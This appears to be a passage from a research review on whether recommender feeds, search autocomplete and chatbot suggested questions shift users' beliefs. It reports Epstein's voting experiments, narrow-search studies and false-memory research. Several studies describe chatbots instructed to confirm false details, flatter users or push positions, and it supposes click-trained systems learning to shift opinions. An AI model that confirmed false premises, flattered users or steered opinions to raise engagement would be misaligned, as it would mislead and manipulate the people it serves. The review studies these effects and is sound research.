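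A field experiment on a short-video platform suggests that retraining can make a temporary change last. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted videos of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase continued for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers think that people's reactions revealed an interest in celebrity videos that the recommender had missed, so it began showing more of them. If so, the system discovered a preference rather than creating one. But the same process could reinforce an interest that the campaign had created, and usage figures alone would not distinguish the two.

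This makes it plausible that a click-trained suggestion system could change its users, but there is no direct evidence that one has. Suggestions like B would explain why the gain in clicks grew during Baidu's test, but the click figures can't show whether they caused it.

### Experiments on people's opinions

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States. In the first three, participants used an imitation of YouTube to watch a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. Each time, the site offered four recommendations. Some participants got a balanced list, with two videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and two on the other. Others got a slanted list, with three on the same side and one on the other.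 People watched for about 23 minutes on average.

The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Opinions changed much less. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slanted lists moved conservatives by 0.03 in one experiment, and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Most other effects on opinion were too small to distinguish from zero. The fourth experiment, which assigned some people a series of increasingly extreme videos, didn't find substantial effects either.

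These results count against the idea that a few slanted recommendations radicalise most viewers, but smaller effects are still possible. A 12-point change in the share of four chosen videos is only about half a video per person. The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, or 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, so they would probably have missed a change as small as the 0.5-point average in the earlier vaccine example. The researchers also say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small vulnerable groups.

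The first video, which the researchers assigned, sometimes mattered more than the recommendations. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that when the recommendations were slanted, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. There was no discernible difference when the recommendations were balanced, which hints that a balanced list can offset a one-sided first video.

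A longer experiment found clearer effects. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, about an eighth of the typical spread between users. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party allegiance did not change detectably.

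Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. The effect of switching it on was measured in only about 1,200 people, all of whom had been using a feed other than X's default, so other users might react differently. In experiments on suggested questions, hiding the suggestions from long-standing users might likewise change nothing even if the suggestions had influenced them earlier, so researchers should also study people who are seeing suggestions for the first time.

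Neither experiment tests whether a system has learned to change opinions in order to get more clicks. Liu and colleagues set the slant of their lists themselves. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so because changing people's politics kept them engaged.

### From videos to questions

The reasoning about incentives applies to suggested questions as well as videos because it doesn't depend on what people are clicking. The size of the effects on opinion may differ, since a video presents its argument directly, while a suggested question leads to an answer that can reject the question's premise. Someone reading about a vaccine who taps "Why does it cause so many side effects?" may learn that serious side effects are rare and end up more confident in the vaccine. On the other hand, a chatbot usually gives one answer written for that person, with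 no opposing video beside it.

Chatbots may also have more information for targeting people. Users often describe their health or worries in conversation, and one of Baidu's systems receives their age and interests. If suggestions moved 2% of users by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would change by only 0.4 points. Studies that report only averages could miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found in simulation.

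*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a mathematical model of users who know that recommendations influence them. In the model, these users can limit how much their opinions change by consuming less of what the system offers, while still getting some benefit from it. A chatbot user could similarly click fewer suggested questions, which would reduce the effect of the answers but do less about the presuppositions in the questions themselves.

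## Experiments on search suggestions and voting preferences

The best-known experiments on whether autocomplete can change opinions are by Robert Epstein, an American psychologist who argues that Google has the power to swing elections. He and his colleagues call autocomplete's influence on opinions the "search suggestion effect". Their first four experiments found that people are drawn to negative suggestions, such as "Mike Pence scandal". Their fifth found large changes in how people said they would vote, but the researchers had made each suggestion lead to search results favouring one candidate, and those results account for most of the change.

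Epstein, Aries and colleagues describe all five experiments in a 2023 preprint. The American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology reproduced it in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), which Epstein submitted to the US Senate. A journal version followed in 2024, according to dblp's *Computers in Human Behavior, Volume 160* (2024).

### The dispute over Hillary Clinton's suggestions

On June 9, 2016, the online news channel SourceFed posted a video claiming that Google was hiding negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate. Epstein's preprint includes screenshots, taken that August, of what three search engines suggested for "hillary clinton is". Yahoo offered ten suggestions, all negative, including "hillary clinton is a liar". Seven of Bing's eight were negative. Google offered only "hillary clinton is winning" and "hillary clinton is awesome".

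Google denied favouring any candidate and said that it did not show disparaging predictions beside a person's name. That rule could explain Clinton's list, but Google didn't apply it consistently, since "donald trump is a" brought up two negative suggestions the next day. We can't tell from a few screenshots whether this was favouritism, uneven filtering or chance. Systematic audits of live autocomplete are better evidence. Epstein and colleagues instead asked how hiding negative suggestions about one candidate would affect undecided voters.

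### Clicks on negative suggestions

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 609 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw two lists of suggestions for Tim Kaine, Clinton's running mate, and two for Mike Pence, Trump's. One list for each man included his name followed by "scandal", while the other had "office" in the same position. Participants could also type their own query. The "scandal" suggestions got 41.6% of the clicks on their lists, about twice the share expected from random choice. They got 5.8 times as many clicks as the "office" suggestions.

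Among undecided voters, the ratio was 14.8. Epstein and colleagues cite this as evidence that undecided voters are the easiest to influence, but the ratio comes from 57 clicks against 4, so four more clicks on "office" would have halved it. The ratio also depends on how dull the alternative is. In the second experiment, which compared "scandal" with a wider mix of neutral suggestions, the ratio was 2.6 for all participants.

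In that second experiment, with 1,126 people, the negative suggestion appeared at different positions in the list. It got 45.0% of clicks overall, and more when it was nearer the top. Liberals clicked "Pence scandal" 48.7% of the time and "Kaine scandal" 30.0% of the time, while for conservatives the figures were 24.0% and 51.0%. Both groups clicked more often on bad news about the candidate they probably already opposed, which limits how many votes the extra clicks could change.

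In the third experiment, 542 people chose among search suggestions about Frederick Trump, Donald Trump's grandfather. One was "suicide", which scores 1.58 on a scale from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive). The others were neutral or positive words. *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online* (Epstein, 2017) gives "fashion" and "holiday" as examples of such words. People clicked "suicide" 45% of the time, compared with about 10% for each alternative. The researchers matched the words for how common and how emotionally arousing they were, but not for how much they would reveal about someone's life. People may have clicked "suicide" because it was the most informative option as well as the most negative. The suggestion also presupposes that Frederick Trump killed himself, but the researchers recorded only clicks, not whether anyone came to believe this.

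The fourth experiment varied the number of suggestions shown to 302 people. The negative suggestion got 51% of clicks in lists of two, 39% in lists of four and 23% in lists of eight. If people had chosen at random between the suggestions and typing their own query, it would have got 33%, 20% and 11%. Longer lists also seemed to make people less likely to type their own query, but this trend was not statistically significant.

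Epstein and colleagues concluded that four suggestions give a search engine the most control, and pointed out that Google usually showed four on computers between 2010 and 2017. Their figures don't support this, since the negative suggestion got more clicks in lists of two than in lists of four. They chose four by rescaling the two trends and finding where they overlapped, which doesn't measure how many people click. The results for position are also puzzling. In lists of eight, the negative suggestion got only 8% of clicks at the top, well below its average of 23%, whereas the top position had helped it in the second and third experiments.

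Participants in these four experiments said which suggestion they would click in an imagined search. They saw no search results, and the researchers didn't measure whether their opinions changed, so the experiments are evidence only about whether suggestions steer people's searches.

### The ranking experiments behind the voting test

To study votes, the researchers added suggestions to an earlier experiment on search rankings. In that experiment, Epstein and Robertson (2015) gave Americans short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rival candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2010. Participants said whom they would vote for before and after spending up to 15 minutes using an imitation search engine. Everyone could read the same 30 web pages, but the order of the results favoured Gillard, Abbott or neither. Epstein and Robertson called the resulting change in votes the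 "search engine manipulation effect".

They measured it with a figure they called vote manipulation power (VMP), which is the percentage increase in the number of people voting for the candidate whom the ranking favours:

*VMP = (votes after − votes before) / votes before × 100*

If a candidate goes from 50 votes out of 100 to 67, the VMP is 34%, even though the net change is only 17 people in 100.

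In an online experiment with 2,100 Americans, votes for the candidate favoured by the search results rose by 37.1% (the VMP). Gillard rose from 317 votes to 489 among the 700 people whose results favoured her, and Abbott from 384 to 472 among the 700 whose results favoured him, an average gain of about 19 percentage points. The VMP was lower when people knew the candidates. It was 19.3% among Americans who said they were familiar with Gillard and Abbott, and 10.6% among 2,150 undecided voters in India, tested during the 2014 national election.

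Zweig argues in *Watching the watchers* that VMP exaggerates the effect because it adds together the shifts towards different candidates. Zweig calculates that the Indian experiment moved only 2% to 4% of participants, depending on the candidate. Zweig is right that VMP differs from the share of voters persuaded, which is about half the VMP in an evenly split race between two candidates. But VMP equals the winning margin in such a race, because each person who switches moves a vote from one candidate to the other.

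Some of the most quoted figures are even weaker. Epstein and Robertson raised the Indian result to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had moved against the bias, which removes evidence that the rankings can backfire. Their 80% figure comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American experiment. As Zweig points out, researchers who check enough subgroups will find some large effects by chance.

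### Adding suggestions to the rankings

The fifth suggestion experiment used the same Australian candidates and 340 American participants, after the researchers excluded people who knew much about either candidate. One group went straight to results that favoured Gillard or Abbott. The other three groups saw one candidate's name in the search box and had to click one of four suggestions below it. Clicking a positive suggestion led to results ranked in that candidate's favour, while clicking a negative one led to the same results in reverse order, favouring the opponent.

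In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) had reported an experiment with the same design and 661 participants. They submitted their summary on September 19, 2017, the day data collection for the later version began, so the two reports probably describe different participants. The vote counts below are calculated from the percentages and group sizes in the 2023 preprint. They show votes for the candidate in the search box or, where there were no suggestions, the candidate the results favoured.

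| Suggestions shown | Votes before and after, 2023 version | VMP, 2023 version | VMP, 2018 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 → 67 of 83 | 39.6% | 37.1% |
| Four positive | 45 → 67 of 91 | 48.9% | 35.6% |
| Three positive, one negative | 40 → 37 of 84 | −7.5% | 1.8% |
| Four negative | 37 → 22 of 82 | −40.5% | −43.4% |

A single negative suggestion wiped out the candidate's gain. This is a real effect of the suggestions, because the researchers assigned people to the lists at random. But we can predict most of it from the rankings alone. Suppose that a share *c* of people click the negative suggestion, and that the two orders of results are equally persuasive in opposite directions. Then:

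*net shift ≈ (1 − 2c) × shift without suggestions*

In the 2018 version, the shift without suggestions was 37.1%. If 40% of people clicked the negative suggestion, the formula predicts a net shift of 7.4%. The actual shift was 1.8%, which the formula predicts if about 48% clicked it. This is consistent with the researchers' statement that "more than 40%" did. In the 2023 version, 45.2% clicked it, so the formula predicts a shift of 3.8%. The actual shift was −7.5%, but the group was so small that the difference amounts to four or five votes.

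Although the average change was near zero, the preprint's test statistic implies that 25 of the 84 people in this group changed their vote, 11 towards the candidate in the search box and 14 away. The suggestions led people to one of two sets of results, which then shifted their votes in opposite directions.

There is little sign that reading the suggestions had an effect of its own. The favoured candidate gained 24 percentage points among people who saw four positive suggestions and 23 among people who saw none, and both groups read the same results. Negative suggestions had no visible effect either. The average impression rating of the candidate the results disfavoured fell from 7.11 to 3.95 among people who saw no suggestions, and slightly less, from 7.24 to 4.30, among those who saw four negative ones. But groups of 80 or 90 people are too small to rule out a modest effect. A better test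 would show people positive or negative suggestions at random, then give everyone the same balanced results whatever they clicked.

### How the researchers arrived at a 90/10 split

According to the preprint's abstract, hiding one candidate's negative suggestions can turn an even split among undecided voters into "more than a 90/10 split". No group came close to this. The most lopsided vote, 67 to 16 (about 81/19), was in the group that saw no suggestions.

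Epstein and colleagues added the 39.6% shift in the group with no suggestions to the 48.9% shift in the group with four positive suggestions to get 88.5%, which would be the winning margin in a 94/6 split. The shifts can't be added this way because the groups contained different people, and each group's shift already measures the whole effect of the search results it saw. Similarly, if a drug produced a 40% improvement in each of two groups of patients, the total improvement would not be 80%.

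In the 2018 version, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez instead added the 35.6% shift towards a candidate with four positive suggestions to the 43.4% shift away from a candidate with four negative ones, which gave a margin of 79%, or roughly 90/10. This is closer to the situation they had in mind, where a search engine protects one candidate and not the other. But if half of voters search for each candidate, the gains in the two groups should be averaged. With the vote counts from the 2023 version, the protected candidate would gain 24 percentage points among one half and 18 among the other, turning an even split into about 71/29. If the unprotected candidate's list had only one negative suggestion, the result would be about 64/36.

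These effects would still be very large in a real election, but they depend on every voter clicking a suggestion and then reading results that strongly favour one side.

### Applying the results to real elections

Real voters usually know more about the candidates than these participants did and have other sources of information. The smaller effect in India suggests that both differences matter. Participants in the fifth experiment had to click a suggestion, whereas people do so in only about 23% of real searches, according to a figure Epstein and colleagues cite. Real suggestions appear only briefly while someone is typing, but participants had to examine the list to choose from it. Mechanical Turk workers are also younger and more educated than Americans in general. Participants voted again as soon as they finished reading, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change would have lasted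 a day, let alone until an election.

The link between suggestions and results may be the experiment's least realistic feature. A search for "Hillary Clinton scandal" would probably bring up critical articles, but might also bring up fact-checks and defences of Clinton. To apply the experiment to Google, we would need to know how far Google's results for negative suggestions favour the opponent.

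Epstein's public claims go well beyond these findings. In 2018, ProMarket published his claim that suggestions could produce a 90/10 split "after just one search" without anyone being aware of it. Yet in the 2023 version of the fifth experiment, 37% of people who saw suggestions appeared to notice that their search results were biased. The researchers reply that a search engine could disguise the bias by mixing in a few results that favor the other side. That worked in their ranking experiments, but they did not try it here. They also never asked whether people noticed bias in the suggestions themselves.

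The preprint also estimates that biased suggestions, together with the results they led to, could have moved between 1.48 and 2 million votes to Clinton in 2016. With some rounding, the calculation is:

*138.8 million voters × 20% undecided × 60–80% using search engines for election information × 23% clicking suggestions × 40% changing their vote*

The last figure comes from the 90/10 claim. Replacing it with the 24-point gain in the group that saw four positive suggestions would reduce the estimate to between 0.9 and 1.2 million, and using the 2% to 4% that Zweig calculated for India would reduce it to roughly 90,000 to 210,000. The estimate may be too low in one respect, because far more than 23% of people probably click a suggestion at least once in six months. But all these estimates assume that Google's suggestions favoured Clinton and led to results as one-sided as those in the experiment,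 that nothing else offset them, and that the changes lasted until people voted.

According to Reason, Epstein later said that all the technology platforms acting together could shift 15 million votes to Joe Biden in 2020. Google told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it does not manipulate search results or change its products to help or harm any candidate or viewpoint. Epstein told the same outlet that the experiment had probably measured "the upper limit" of the effect, but argued that repeated exposure would make it stronger. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) reported experiments in which repeated exposure to similarly biased content produced larger shifts.

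None of the experiments tests whether Google has tried to influence an election. *Search Engine Agendas*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that Epstein acknowledged after the 2015 ranking study that there was no evidence of any search company manipulating election rankings. Ramesh Srinivasan, who studies technology and politics at the University of California, Los Angeles, was unconvinced by conservatives' claims that Google was victimising Republicans. But the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019) reported that he called the wider issue of how search engines shape people's views "extremely important".

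### Replications and related experiments

The ranking effect has held up in repeated tests, many of them by Epstein's own laboratory. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, found a shift of 39.0% in a replication that was part of a study of 3,600 people in 39 countries. Epstein and Li, in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all*, found shifts of 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay, among people without strong views on these topics.

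Independent work supports a narrower version of the ranking effect. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), researchers randomly gave people search results in either the most or the least biased order. The amount of bias helped predict how far people's opinions moved, but only when they opened the articles. This fits the fifth suggestion experiment, in which what people read after clicking seems to have mattered much more than the list they clicked on.

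Independent replications of the suggestion experiments are hard to find. The two versions of the fifth experiment agree fairly well, but they come from the same laboratory and use the same design, including the link between suggestions and results.

An experiment on writing tools gives more reason to think that suggestions can change opinions without a click. According to Scientific American, researchers led by a team at Cornell University tested an AI autocomplete tool that favoured one side of an issue as people wrote essays. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that participants' opinions moved towards that side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. But the tool offered arguments to people who were already writing about the issue,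 so a few words in a search box might have much less effect.

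## Experiments on how the wording of a question changes what people believe

In the voting experiments, people's opinions seemed to follow the search results they read, and the suggestions mattered mostly because of the results they led to. Experiments on other subjects come closer to separating the effect of a question from the effect of its answer. People who look up "caffeine health risks" end up thinking worse of caffeine than people who look up its benefits, mainly because they read different answers. A misleading question can also make someone remember a false detail even when no answer follows, although researchers have struggled to replicate one of the most famous findings of this kind.

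### Narrow questions and narrow answers

Leung and Urminsky (2025) report the largest set of experiments in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They ran 21 studies and preregistered 14 of them, recording their plans in advance. They recruited 9,906 people and kept 8,877 after exclusions for reasons such as failed attention checks. They use "narrow search effect" to mean that people's beliefs shape their search terms, search tools return results that match those terms, and people therefore revise their beliefs less than they would after reading something broader.

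To test the first step, the researchers asked 768 people what they believed about six topics and what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypotheses rated which way, if any, each search term leaned. The share of terms that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak, at 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

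The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 other people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had picked a search term to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out hardly changed the result. The narrowing therefore seems to be mostly unintentional, though some people may not have wanted to admit doing it on purpose.

To test how search terms affect beliefs, Leung and Urminsky assigned the terms at random, because people who choose different terms already disagree. In six experiments with 1,658 people in total, each person googled one of two opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and then rated their beliefs. In a later experiment, 774 people instead read ChatGPT's reply to one of the terms.

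The table shows the differences in belief as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Researchers often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Topic | Correlation between prior belief and search term | Effect of opposite terms, Google (*d*) | Effect of opposite terms, ChatGPT (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 0.13 | 1.08 | Unclear |
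| Future gas prices | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Economic effects of coronavirus | 0.24 | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Social impact of bitcoin | 0.21 | 0.69 | Not tested |

The published ChatGPT figure for caffeine is 0.1, but the paper describes the effect as highly significant. A difference that small can't be highly significant with about 97 people in each group, so either the figure or the reported significance is probably a misprint.

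ChatGPT's replies mentioned the other side. For example, its answer about the benefits of caffeine included a warning that too much can cause insomnia. Opposite questions still left people about half a standard deviation apart on the other three topics. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and newer chatbots may give more balanced answers to the same questions.

A follow-up test checked whether the wording of the search term affected beliefs by itself. The researchers showed 251 people the same search results, but told each person that the results were for the benefits of caffeine, its risks, or both. The groups' beliefs did not detectably differ, which suggests that the effect came from the results and not from the search term. This is close to the test missing from the voting experiments. With only about 84 people per group, though, it could easily have missed a small effect of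 wording.

Another experiment was more like ordinary searching. Each of 674 people named a food or drink, then entered their own search term into a search engine that the researchers had built. The engine ignored the term and showed Google's results for either the health benefits or the health risks of that item. People who saw the benefits rated its healthiness 4.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.62 for those who saw the risks. The paper gives an effect size of 1.97, but its test statistic implies about 0.35. Both groups found the results about equally useful and relevant, so people may not see a one-sided answer as a poor one.

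The changes can also affect what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 Dutch students google either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then let them choose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had looked up the benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had looked up the risks.

### How much people's own wording matters

These large effects come from assigning people opposite search terms. When people choose their own, the wording seems to matter much less. In one experiment, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. Some used their own terms, and the others searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks".

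Among people who used their own search terms, each extra point of belief before searching was associated with 0.64 extra points afterwards, compared with 0.55 among those who used the broad term. The difference was statistically significant, so the broad search did weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs. But the direction of people's search terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%, so other factors mostly explain why people who liked caffeine before searching still liked it afterwards.

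A suggested question that diverts a user from what they were going to ask is more like an assigned search term than one the user chose. If someone was going to type something neutral but instead taps a question about risks, the suggestion has introduced a slant. The assigned-term experiments therefore give a rough idea of how much such a suggestion could change a person's beliefs, but not of how often suggestions divert people.

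### Warning users and broadening answers

Leung and Urminsky tried two ways of getting users to correct for their own narrow searches. In the first, they asked half of 130 people to search for information about caffeine a second time. If people noticed that their first search was one-sided, the second should have weakened the correlation between their earlier and final beliefs. Instead it was 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was small, but it gives no sign that simply searching again helps.

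The other approach, asking people to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs, did better. The researchers assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. The two groups' beliefs were 1.67 points apart on the seven-point scale when the prompt came after people had rated their beliefs, but only 0.87 points apart when it came before the search. The earlier prompt therefore removed about half the effect, which is substantial for a single question, but it required people to think about a search they hadn't yet done.

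Changing the search results required no effort from users. In one experiment, 770 people used a custom search engine to find out how thinking abilities change with age. Half saw results for their own search terms, and half saw a mixture of positive and negative results whatever they had typed. The second group ended up more positive about ageing than the first (3.88 against 3.28). In a smaller experiment on caffeine, alternating results for the user's own term with results for a broad one also changed people's average beliefs.

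The researchers then tested the same idea with a chatbot. They had 793 people write a question about age and mental abilities, and randomly gave each person either a narrow or a broad answer of about 250 words. For narrow answers, they instructed the chatbot to give the most relevant and accurate answer. For broad answers, they instructed it to give a balanced view with pros and cons and several perspectives. Average beliefs were 3.98 after the broad answers and 3.40 after the narrow ones. Users rated the two kinds of answer as similarly useful and relevant.

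These experiments show that the breadth of an answer changes what people conclude, but the researchers didn't test whether broader answers made those conclusions more accurate. Leung and Urminsky also warn that broader answers can do harm when much of the available material is false. For example, someone who asks where Barack Obama was born needs the answer rather than a range of viewpoints.

A company could broaden the suggestions as well as the answers. In a survey of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. This is weak evidence that they would use one, since saying yes takes no effort, but it suggests that many people would not mind an invitation to look beyond their original question.

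### Leading questions and false memories

People can also pick up a belief from a question before they get an answer. The best-known experiments on this are in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), by Loftus and Palmer. They showed 45 students seven short films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into", "hit" or "contacted" each other. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed" and 31.8 for "contacted".

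In their second experiment, 150 students watched a film of one accident, and a week later the researchers asked whether they had seen any broken glass, which the film did not show. Of the 50 students whose earlier question about speed used the word "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 whose question used "hit" and 6 of the 50 who were not asked about speed.

The speed result has not held up well. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, found no overall effect of the verb among 1,204 people, even when they compared "smashed" with "contacted". They also list several earlier failed replications. In an exploratory analysis, people who wrote shorter descriptions of the accident were more likely to show the effect, which hints that wording matters more when someone has a weaker grasp of what happened. If this also applies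 to suggested questions, novices would be the most susceptible.

Holmes and colleagues did not retest the broken-glass question. Rolf Zwaan, a psychologist preparing a large replication in about 20 languages, reports in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that Loftus told him the students may have heard glass breaking. If so, some of them may have combined a real sound with the suggestion in the question, which would complicate this result too.

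A verb such as "smashed" exaggerates an event that did happen. "Why does it cause so many side effects?" is closer to a question that presupposes something false, such as how fast a car was going when it ran a stop sign that wasn't there. Research on false information supplied after an event has held up better. *The misinformation effect* (2026), a replication of a 1978 experiment by Loftus and colleagues, found a robust effect on memory, although part of it came from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted (demand effects).

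Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested misleading questions from a chatbot. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. One group had no interview. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details. One mentioned the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

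The three interviewed groups got the same questions in different ways. One group filled in an online survey. Another answered a scripted chatbot, which went straight to the next question after each reply. The third answered a generative chatbot built on GPT-4, which commented on each reply. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details, so when someone said there was a camera by the car, it agreed and explained why this was important evidence.

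Afterwards, everyone took a memory test that covered the five false details. They took it again a week later.

| Interview | False details remembered, same day | False details remembered, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are average shares of the five details, not shares of people. In the survey, which gave no feedback, the misleading questions doubled the rate of false memories. Asking the same questions through a scripted chatbot made no detectable difference. The generative chatbot's additional effect probably came from confirming the false details, which a developer could avoid by instructing it to correct them.

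In one exchange, a participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

The false memories induced by the generative chatbot lasted, as Chan and colleagues emphasise, but people who had no interview caught up somewhat, perhaps because the memory test had also mentioned the false details. The gap in false memories between generative chatbot users and people without an interview fell from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, while the gap for people who took the survey fell only from 10.8 to 8.8. Generative chatbot users also remained more confident in their false memories than people without an interview.

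This experiment is the best evidence here that a presupposition alone can change what someone believes, but it probably overstates the effect of a suggested follow-up question. Participants had to answer each misleading question, whereas a chatbot user can ignore a suggestion. The researchers told people in both chatbot groups that they were talking to a police chatbot, which people might expect to know the facts of the case. Participants also couldn't rewatch the video to check a question's premise, whereas someone who taps a suggested question gets an answer that may correct its premise.

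### Chatbots, web search and political opinions

Early research on chatbot search tested whether conversation makes people's questions more one-sided. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt relief. Participants used a conventional search engine, a GPT-4 chatbot that linked to sources, or one that didn't. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents, and everyone had to make at least three queries.

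Queries that favoured participants' existing views outnumbered those that went against them by 1.5% of all queries with web search, but by 15.0% and 16.2% with the two chatbots. People may argue more when they write full sentences to a system that replies conversationally. One participant, for example, used a query to call American colleges "overpriced and greedy".

The more one-sided questions did not lead to a detectable change in opinion. On a six-point scale, people moved towards their existing view by an average of 0.03 points with web search and 0.08 with the chatbot that gave no links, and away from it by 0.08 with the chatbot that did. Their essays were about equally one-sided across the three groups. When people then read two new articles, chatbot users agreed with the one on their own side by 1.8 or 1.9 points more than with the opposing one on a five-point scale, compared with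 0.8 for people who had used web search. So chatbot users may have become less receptive to the other side, even though their stated positions had not detectably changed.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave people chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. The lean in people's queries was 42.9% with an agreeable chatbot and 15.6% with a neutral one. Opinions in the agreeable group moved 0.27 points further in the direction people already leaned, while opinions in the neutral group did not change. This difference was just short of statistical significance. A chatbot that disagreed with people did not make their queries noticeably more balanced. The neutral group consisted of chatbot users from the first experiment, so comparisons with it were not fully randomised.

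Two larger trials in Britain found little difference between chatbots and web search. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, also surveyed 2,499 people just after the 2024 general election and estimated that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote.

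In the first trial, 1,147 people rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated the statements again. Research made people more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones. The improvement was about the same for both methods, but chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, about two minutes faster than search engine users.

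Chatbots and search had about the same effect, but the study does not rule out a difference between them. In Luettgau and colleagues' statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 units, and the gap between chatbots and search was 0.02 units, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots would be roughly a third less effective than search at the low end of that range and 50% more effective at the high end. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and the range extends well beyond that.

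The second trial, with 1,711 people, compared ordinary GPT-4o with two altered versions. The researchers showed one version the user's opinions and instructed it to be as sycophantic as possible. They instructed the other to persuade the user of a randomly chosen position, using only true information. Neither instruction detectably changed how well people distinguished true statements from false ones, and the researchers concluded that the altered chatbots did not change people's views any more than the ordinary one did.

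That conclusion is too strong, because the persuasive chatbot argued for opposite positions with different users, so its effects could have cancelled out in the average. A sycophantic chatbot could likewise push people on opposite sides further apart. The analysis the researchers describe compares altered and ordinary chatbots without separating users by the direction of the push. Their measure of extremism counts people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, so it would miss someone who went from mild to strong agreement.

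### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less than they appear to because they compared different things. Leung and Urminsky compared opposite questions asked with the same tool, while Luettgau and colleagues compared different tools and let everyone ask their own questions. If people ask equally one-sided questions in Google and in a chatbot, the tools will seem equivalent even though the questions strongly affect what people believe.

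The researchers also measured different kinds of belief. Someone who reads only true statements about caffeine can still form a high or low opinion of it, depending on which ones they read. The question of how many migrants arrived in Britain in 2023 has a definite answer, which a competent search will usually find however the question is worded. Slanted suggestions should therefore matter most for overall judgements, such as whether a vaccine is worth having, and least for facts that are easy to look up.

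Whether the answers are balanced probably matters too. Sharma and colleagues' neutral chatbots drew on documents from both sides, which may be why one-sided questions didn't change people's stated opinions. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, the results usually matched the slant of the search term. A brief mention of the other side, like the ones in ChatGPT's replies, wasn't enough to cancel the effect. A chatbot company has some control over the harm a slanted suggestion can do, because it produces both the suggestion and the answer.

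### The missing experiment

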